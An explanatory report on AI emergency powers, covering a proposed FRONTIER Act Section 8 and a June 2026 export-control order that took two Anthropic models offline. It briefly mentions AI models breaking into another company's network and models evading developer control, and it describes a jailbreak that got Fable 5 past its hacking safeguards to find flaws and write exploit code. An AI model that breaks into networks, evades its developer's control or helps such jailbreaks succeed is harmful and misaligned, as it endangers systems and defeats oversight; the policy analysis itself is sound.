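# Oversight of Emergency Powers over AI Systems: Public Dockets, Internal Review and External Bodies

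## Emergency powers over AI systems and why their use is reviewed

An emergency power over AI is a government's legal authority to make a developer suspend or restrict an AI model immediately, before the hearing, consultation or court case that would ordinarily come first. In the United States, an agency that wants to stop a company from doing something usually has to tell the company what it intends, hear the response, and then base its decision on a record that a judge can review. Under an emergency order, the company must comply as soon as the official decides, and any hearing takes place after the model has been shut off.

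Lawmakers have long written powers like this for other dangers. The Clean Air Act contains one, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §7603*. When pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger to health, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency can ask a court to stop it. If a lawsuit would not bring protection in time, the agency head can issue an order without going to court first. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the agency goes to court within that period, the order runs for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows. The court becomes involved after the order instead of before it, and the time limit gives the agency a reason to go to court.

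Ordinary procedure catches many mistakes before a decision binds anyone. An emergency order skips that stage, so the checks have to follow quickly or be built into the order, for example as an expiry date or a duty to record reasons.

### Who can order what

The most detailed scheme for AI is still a proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* tracks the bill. It grew out of a much wider 45-section draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI described that draft as a compromise in which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had long wanted more oversight of AI, accepted that federal law would override many state AI laws. Backers of H.R. 9925 had hoped for a hearing in November 2026 and a House floor vote in December.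 The bill should be treated as pending, and its July text as open to amendment.

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. An order can be limited to certain users or one channel of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

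The condition for an order is an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the definition comes in layers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
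- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Such a risk counts as imminent when it is "present or impending". Read literally, those words describe the risk rather than the harm, so a foreseeable risk of a disaster some years away is arguably present today. A court might well give "imminent" its everyday meaning, since Congress would have chosen the word for a reason. Still, the text gives a Secretary more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests, and it sets no minimum probability.

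Orders under Section 8 come in two stages. A provisional order rests on a preliminary judgement and lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing one, but can skip both if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the principal reasons, and it lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. A provisional order followed by a final order could therefore keep a model offline for 135 days on one full finding.

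Section 8 would also be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to challenge an attempt to do so by other means. However, this limit applies only to actions taken on that ground, so an official who restricted a model for another stated reason, such as trade policy, could argue that it does not apply.

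An earlier and much blunter design was the *Model Legislation* (2024) from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that wrote template bills for Congress. It proposed a new federal agency for frontier AI, with emergency powers. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, quotes several of these powers from the draft: seizing or encrypting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), barring named people from AI systems or hardware, and imposing a general moratorium on the use or development of frontier AI. *RTFB*, Zvi's section-by-section commentary on the bill, reports that the President could declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, and that anything longer would require Congress to act.

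Sources disagree about how long the agency's head could act alone. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, the critic Neil Chilson said six months, long enough for one appointee to shut down the whole frontier industry. Green-Lowe (2024), CAIP's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers lapse after two months unless the President approves them. His figure is probably more reliable because he was speaking for the drafters. Even a two-month moratorium on the whole industry would be a far larger act than anything in Section 8, which applies to developers individually.

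CAIP's second proposal, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, was narrower. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and its emergency provisions would compensate innocent parties. The announcement does not specify a trigger or time limit for the emergency powers. Compensation is an interesting addition because it would attach a financial cost to mistaken orders, and Section 8 has no similar provision.

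Two further proposals appeared in the summer of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the Department of Homeland Security could then order companies to act against a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have regulators set safety standards in the ordinary way. The government would step in directly only when an imminent threat developed too quickly for those standards to address, and a judge would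 promptly review the intervention.

Existing American law offers less tailored tools. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the executive order of June 2, 2026 asks agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before release, so the order is not such a tool. Export controls, however, are binding. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends specified technology abroad or releases it to foreign nationals inside the country, and it can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an is-informed letter. The department must cite a risky foreign end use or end user. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but the company must stop the activity until it receives the licence, and a developer that cannot tell its foreign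 users from its American ones may have to cut off both. The requirement has no expiry date. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an episode the Brennan Center called chaotic.

The Defense Production Act is less suited to switching off a dangerous product because it gives no express power to do so. It lets the President put government contracts ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A government that wanted to use the Act to switch off a product would have to argue, for instance, that moving computing capacity away from a developer counts as allocation.

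European Union law already allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, under Article 93 of the AI Act, and to fine a provider that refuses. These enforcement powers began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Commission may request such measures where "necessary and appropriate", a looser test than Section 8's, and Article 93 sets no time limit. The provider normally has at least ten working days to be heard beforehand. Article 93 works as an emergency power only when the matter is urgent and the Commission acts first and hears the provider afterwards.

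China appears to be at the planning stage. Its revised national emergency response plan of 2025 lists AI safety among the hazards that authorities should prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan is a framework for coordinating agencies and, unlike Section 8, does not name an official or set a threshold or deadline. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in particular areas during a major security incident, which could cut people off from a model without any order to its developer.

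| Instrument | Status | Who can order what | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | Bill | Commerce Secretary: suspend or restrict a developer's frontier model | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days provisional; 90 days final, renewable |
| CAIP bill, 2024 | Template bill | President or agency head: seize weights, bar access, impose a moratorium | AI-related national security risk | Two months without the President (six, according to Reason); one year with; longer needs Congress |
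| CAIP bill, 2025 | Template bill | Federal intervention, with compensation | An "AI emergency" | None in the announcement |
| Export controls | Law | Commerce Department: require a licence, if need be by private letter | Risky foreign end use or end user | None |
| Defense Production Act | Law | President: prioritise contracts, allocate resources | National defence | None for a single order; Congress must periodically renew most of the act |
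| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | European Commission: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |
| China's emergency plan | Government plan | Agencies coordinate a response | AI safety incident | None |

### The errors that oversight should catch

The obvious error is an order that the facts do not support. Officials in an emergency act on early and partial information, and some of it will be wrong. A mistaken safety order costs the developer revenue, and it can also make people less safe. The Brennan Center points out that the Anthropic model behind Fable 5 can help governments, banks, utilities and hospitals find and patch security flaws in their software. Switching off a model like that leaves some of those flaws open.

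An official may also issue an order for a motive other than the stated one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the American left, argues that the administration used the June 2026 export controls to punish Anthropic for not complying with its requests. It also argues that the company had earlier suffered for trying to negotiate the terms of its defence work, and that other developers would take the controls as a threat. If so, the voluntary framework of June 2 is voluntary in name only. The argument rests mostly on the sequence of events and comes from a political opponent of the administration, so it falls well short of proof. This kind of error is hard to catch because an order issued out of honest fear can have the same wording as one issued out of a grudge. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to see the evidence the official had at the time and to know how the official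 treated rival companies with similar models.

Other orders are justified when issued but no longer justified two months later, because the developer has repaired the safeguard or further tests have shown that the danger was smaller than it looked. The restriction stays because nobody has a strong reason to lift it. Officials take the blame if they lift an order and something then goes wrong, but they rarely hear from the people who went without the model. Section 8 addresses this by setting expiry dates, which export-control letters lack, and by requiring that an order be withdrawn once the risk has passed.

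The last error is for the government to do nothing about a real danger, which leaves no order to review. Section 8 is weaker against this error because it provides that the Secretary "may" act, not that the Secretary must. Another part of the bill would require the very largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private assessor. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, but nothing in Section 8 obliges the Secretary to give reasons for leaving a referral unanswered. The section does not cover a model trained with less than the threshold amount of computing, whatever the model can do, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Warnings from inside a company may not arrive either.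 *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the bill creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but drops the whistleblower protections of the earlier draft.

### The worry that review is too slow

Some people who take AI risk seriously think the greater danger is too many checks on emergency powers. Zvi asks whether a President who concludes that an AI system poses an imminent threat to national security should have to ask Congress to pass a law. He dislikes states of emergency and knows that governments can manufacture them. But he expects a government facing a real AI emergency to act with or without a statute, and he would rather it use a power defined and limited by law.

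CAIP's 2024 bill gave AI developers repeated chances to appeal when the agency refused a permit. Criminal courts give defendants similar chances because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid. Zvi thinks this approach is backwards for AI permits, where the error to fear most is letting a dangerous model through. Jules Robins, a reader he quotes, worried that some of the bill's checks on officials would get in the way of the work.

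The strength of this objection depends on when the review happens. A hearing that must finish before the order takes effect could be fatal in a fast-moving incident, but a hearing two weeks afterwards doesn't delay the shutdown, because the model is already off. Section 8 and the Clean Air Act both place the hearing after the order takes effect. Part of the objection remains, because staff who are writing up a finding are not working on the incident, and an official who expects to defend every order may hesitate over a borderline one. Zvi's argument about errors also assumes that the danger is real, which an official acting in haste may have got wrong.

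### The parts of oversight

Oversight of an emergency order starts with the official's written finding. The agency files it in a docket, which is a numbered, dated and indexed file of everything issued or submitted in the matter. If the docket is public, anyone can read it except for the redactions, the passages the agency removes to protect secrets. The agency can then review its own decision internally, through a hearing officer or an inspector general. An expiry date forces a further review, and the agency can withdraw all or part of the order sooner, which is called rescission.

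Outside bodies also check the use of emergency powers. An advisory body can examine an order and recommend a change but cannot overturn it. Some outside reviewers have more force because they can cancel an order or are legally required to report on it. Legislators who receive notice of an order can question the official responsible and, if necessary, change the power itself, and courts can set the order aside.

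Any of these checks can amount to nominal oversight, which exists in law but changes nothing in practice. A statute's wording is a poor guide to whether oversight is nominal. How agencies acted after a reviewer objected is better evidence, and most of it comes from energy, aviation, nuclear safety, surveillance and public order, where emergency powers have a long record.

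## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

AI has had one large case of its own so far. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mythos 5 came back for a limited group of organisations on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The department did not publish the order, so outsiders know about it from letters that reporters saw, Anthropic's posts, officials who mostly spoke anonymously, and a later congressional hearing.

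### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both came out on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic goes further and says it had the government's explicit approval. No published document settles whether the government approved the launch or only did not object.

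Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

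Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. The Anthropic source's account places the 90-minute deadline in the phone call, which seems to have had no legal force of its own, though some later accounts attach the deadline to the letter.

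### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls mostly work through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence for particular destinations, and every exporter reads the same list. For an is-informed letter, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The department concludes that something the company exports carries an unacceptable risk of reaching a prohibited use or user. The clause it used against Anthropic, Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia.
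2. It notifies the company that the exports named in the letter now need a licence. The requirement applies at once.
3. A company that carries on without a licence risks criminal and civil penalties.
4. If the company applies, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application alongside Commerce.
5. The department decides when to withdraw the requirement. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report.

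The other departments therefore review a request to resume the activity but need not review the decision to stop it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and that the rules did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

BIS can keep these letters private because the regulation lets it notify a company individually instead of publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards public restrictions. Privacy makes some sense in those cases, since a published letter could warn a suspect buyer and expose the seller's customers, but less for a product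 whose disappearance hundreds of millions of people could notice. The department may have had good grounds to withhold the details of the jailbreak, but it could have redacted those and published the rest.

### What was new about this one

Earlier letters typically restricted sales of particular items to particular counterparties. The Anthropic letter covered every destination and every foreign person. It applied even to people inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in California, through the "deemed export" rule on releases to foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this reach unprecedented because the military-intelligence clause concerns specific countries and the letter applied to every country.

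The letter also treated the use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that authority now. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

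Lutnick also cited Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Four members of the House pointed out that month that the same section provides for interagency consultation and public notice when the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's explanation that is-informed letters skip interagency review therefore does not obviously cover a control that also rests on this section.

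Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the letter aside, although export control law leaves little room for such challenges. The controls ended within three weeks, and Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### The government's reasons

The news agencies that saw the letter described it differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws about that kind of use. Both descriptions can be right if the letter named the danger that the regulation requires but not the facts behind it. Anthropic also said it received no specifics.

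Officials gave reporters fuller reasons for the order. A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On this account, officials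 were reacting to the company's attitude as much as to the flaw. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

There was also an older dispute over access to Mythos. According to Axios, the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the government had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that suspected access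 by a China-linked group contributed to the decision. People close to Anthropic say it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the Fable jailbreak.

Concern about foreign access explains the order better than the jailbreak does. Barring foreigners would not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak. The breach of Fable's safeguards also did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous, since that model already had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners. Still, officials may simply have used the quickest legal tool they had.

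Kessler gave Congress another account on July 14, saying the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group elsewhere in the department. If CAISI evaluated Amazon's finding before the letter went out, it had about a day to do so. It might also have relied on tests from before the launch.

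### The objections

On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to the company, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that based each decision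 on technical facts.

On June 30, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Its first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Several weaker models also found the same vulnerabilities as Fable.

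Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, since the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter urging the government to reverse the restrictions. It had more than 80 signatures on June 14 and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. Many of them were probably relying on public accounts without having seen the report, so Moussouris's opinion is better evidence on the technical point than the number of signatures.

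Other observers had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had promoted Mythos as too dangerous for general release. In a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus said that a firm that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Mayer Brown criticized the letter's legal reach but thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for the finding about foreign military intelligence.

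The public evidence favors Anthropic on the narrow question of whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and the government published no comparable test. But the evidence comes from Anthropic and a reader it chose, and it covers only the tasks that Amazon tried. Officials may have worried that if researchers could get past the safeguards within three days of launch, somebody else would soon find a worse method. That is a respectable argument for a short pause, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the government's argument. The FRONTIER Act would have made some of the reasoning public.

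In the meantime, people guessed at the motives for the June order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute over military uses of its models, and some observers saw the order as an extension of that dispute. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Just Security suggested that Commerce could easily remedy the uncertainty by publishing guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

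### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15. The talks had stalled by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build such safeguards.

Lutnick made the first concession in a letter of June 26. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, and that the safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to have Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex listed the partners. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline. The department therefore released the version with fewer safeguards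 first, which is reasonable if the main worry is who the users are.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter, which said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

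According to Anthropic's account of the settlement, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides would have had specific criteria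 to argue about.

It is hard to say which of these changes satisfied the department. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with access by foreign nationals, which the order had restricted. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had prompted the order.

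Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), another law firm's analysis, criticizes the withdrawal letter for setting no criteria for reimposing the controls, guaranteeing no process, and offering nothing to the business customers who had lost access without notice. Reserving the power to reimpose the controls probably changed little in law, since the department could have sent a new is-informed letter at any time. In practice, it turned Anthropic's promises into conditions, with a shutdown as the penalty for breaking them. The department can also act when "circumstances change", so Anthropic could face another shutdown even if it kept every promise.

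On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the officially voluntary process in the June 2 executive order.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans put the first formal questions to Lutnick in a letter dated June 18, while the models were still offline (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order, the date officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and the name of whoever could restore access. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor.

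Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the State, Treasury and Commerce secretaries and three White House officials on August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators accept that the government may have been responding to a real danger, but object that the standards and the negotiations were hidden. They also criticise the administration for being passive about other risks, citing the OpenAI models that broke into another company's network in July. Their nine questions are in effect a list of missing safeguards.

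| Missing safeguard | Questions | What the senators wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 1, 2 | When a model is risky enough to restrict, and under which laws |
| Responsible officials | 3, 4 | Who assesses the risk and who decides; whether independent experts can take part in testing |
| Rebuttal | 5 | How a company gets notice, submits technical evidence, fixes the problem and appeals |
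| Criteria for lifting | 6 | What justifies imposing, narrowing or ending a restriction, and whether similar models get similar treatment |
| Records of informal demands | 7 | What legal authority lies behind changes that officials request, and how agencies record them |
| Limits on side effects | 8, 9 | How to spare harmless users; whether restrictions push customers towards Chinese models |

Question 7 goes furthest beyond formal orders. It asks how agencies document, under public records and administrative procedure laws, the changes that officials seek informally, including under threat of export controls. A file containing only the three Lutnick letters would omit the 90-minute telephone demand, the discussions that produced Fable's new classifier, and the request to OpenAI, though each affected what the public could use.

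The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. None of the offices immediately responded to CyberScoop's request for comment (*Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, 2026). No reply to the senators appears to have become public since, though the administration may have answered privately. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework on time, according to Axios reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In August it still had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

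## The written finding and the public docket

Several of the senators' August questions were about which officials decide, on what evidence, and where agencies file requests that never become orders. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require some of this information to be recorded. It specifies what an emergency order and the finding behind it must contain, and would require the Commerce Secretary to publish part of that record.

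### What the Secretary would have to write

Three subsections of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives hold the requirements. Subsection (b) deals with the finding, the written statement of facts and principal reasons, to which the Secretary must sometimes attach a technical assessment. Subsection (c) deals with the order, which has to contain:

- the names of the developer and the models;
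- a description, with "reasonable particularity", of the acts or circumstances that create the risk;
- the preliminary basis for the decision if the order is provisional, or the full written finding if it is final;
- the restrictions and a timeline for complying with them;
- the criteria for rescission;
- any corrective action by the developer that could remove the risk.

Subsection (e) also requires a Secretary who issues a provisional order without the usual notice to explain in writing why the danger left no time for notice, and to serve that explanation on the developer with the order.

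A Secretary could satisfy these rules with a finding that gives a fact and a reason but lets nobody check either. It could state only that testing revealed serious hacking abilities and that the Secretary therefore considers the risk imminent. A more useful finding would report, for example, that on a given date testers with an ordinary paid account got working attack code for a type of power-grid controller in 7 of 20 attempts, and would explain how a single such attack could do more than $1 billion in damage. With those details, an engineer could repeat the test and a lawyer could compare the result with the statute.

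Arguments would probably start with the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). In June, Anthropic's main technical defence was that eight other AI models could do what Fable 5 had done. That comparison would not fit the exclusion, because those models were foundation models too. It could still matter under another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available". That part does not rule out AI models as public sources. A finding that ignored the comparison would leave the most likely dispute unresolved.

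The rescission criteria matter most to the developer, because the Secretary must withdraw the order once the developer meets them. Engineers can work toward a criterion such as "a new filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of attacks", but "when the Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe" gives them no target. The bill would arguably allow the vaguer criterion, since it requires reasonable particularity in the description of the risk but not in the criteria. The description of corrective action could supply the missing target, though the Secretary needs to include one only if the developer could fix the problem.

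The bill requires more of a private assessor's report than of the Secretary's written finding. An independent verification organization has to describe the scope of its assessment, the period covered, the materials it reviewed, its methods and anything that limited its work. A responsible person then has to sign a certificate that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The Secretary's finding doesn't have to meet any of these requirements. It can also omit contrary evidence, milder restrictions that the department considered, and the advice of the Under Secretary for AI Security, even if the Under Secretary thought the order was a mistake. A provisional order written overnight may have to be short on detail, but a final order comes at least ten days later, which should be enough time to add a page on the evidence against it.

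### Reasons written at the time

An official who writes down the reasons for an order on the day it is issued does not yet know how events will turn out. Two months later, the same official knows which explanation the press believed and which claims proved true, and can honestly misremember the decision as better founded than it was. Officials' accounts of the June order differed in this way, and because no text was published, outsiders could not compare them with the original reasons.

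Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), American courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2020 to the government's decision to end a programme that protected people brought to the country illegally as children. A new Homeland Security Secretary had written a fuller memorandum nine months after the original decision, and the court declined to consider the reasons that appeared only there.

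An official can also give a prompt, written reason that is untrue. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would ask about citizenship, and wrote that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents later showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that the stated reason seemed "contrived". The challengers won on that point because they could compare his memorandum, which looked adequate on its own, with emails and drafts. The records behind a finding therefore need to be kept along with it.

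The explanation for skipping notice needs particular care because the justification depends on how many hours were available. A good explanation would record when the department learned of the danger, how long notice would have taken, and what could have gone wrong in the meantime. Officials who had known about a flaw for two weeks would find it hard to write that they could not give the developer an afternoon's notice. Having to write the explanation may therefore deter officials from skipping notice without good reason, even before anyone else reads it.

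### Technical assessments and secret tests

Outside experts could examine the technical assessment more closely than any other part of a finding, but the bill requires the Secretary to prepare one only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". If such methods exist, the department must apply them to the developer's activities before the Secretary makes the finding. If they don't, the Secretary can issue a final order based on a narrative alone. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without an assessment whether or not methods exist, which is easier to defend because proper testing takes time.

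Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. Publishing its tests would create extra work for the department before every final order and give the developer something specific to dispute, so the department has an incentive to keep them private. That incentive is out of place in a bill about accountability, and the drafters could remove it by setting a deadline for publication.

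An outsider can learn very little from an assessment based on unpublished methods. Suppose the department reports that a model scored 62 on the government's hacking test, where the limit is 60. A reader could not interpret that score without knowing what the tasks were, how many attempts the model had, whether a human expert helped it, and how a rival model or an ordinary search engine would have scored. The reader also could not tell whether the limit was 60 before the department tested this model. Someone who suspected officials of singling out one company could not check whether they had.

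The government currently tends towards secrecy. Haug Partners, a law firm, explains that the June 2 executive order requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to determine which models fall under the voluntary framework. The administration also declined to publish the finished framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). If the Commerce Department used those classified benchmarks to support an order under Section 8, they would not be published methods, so the duty to prepare an assessment would not apply.

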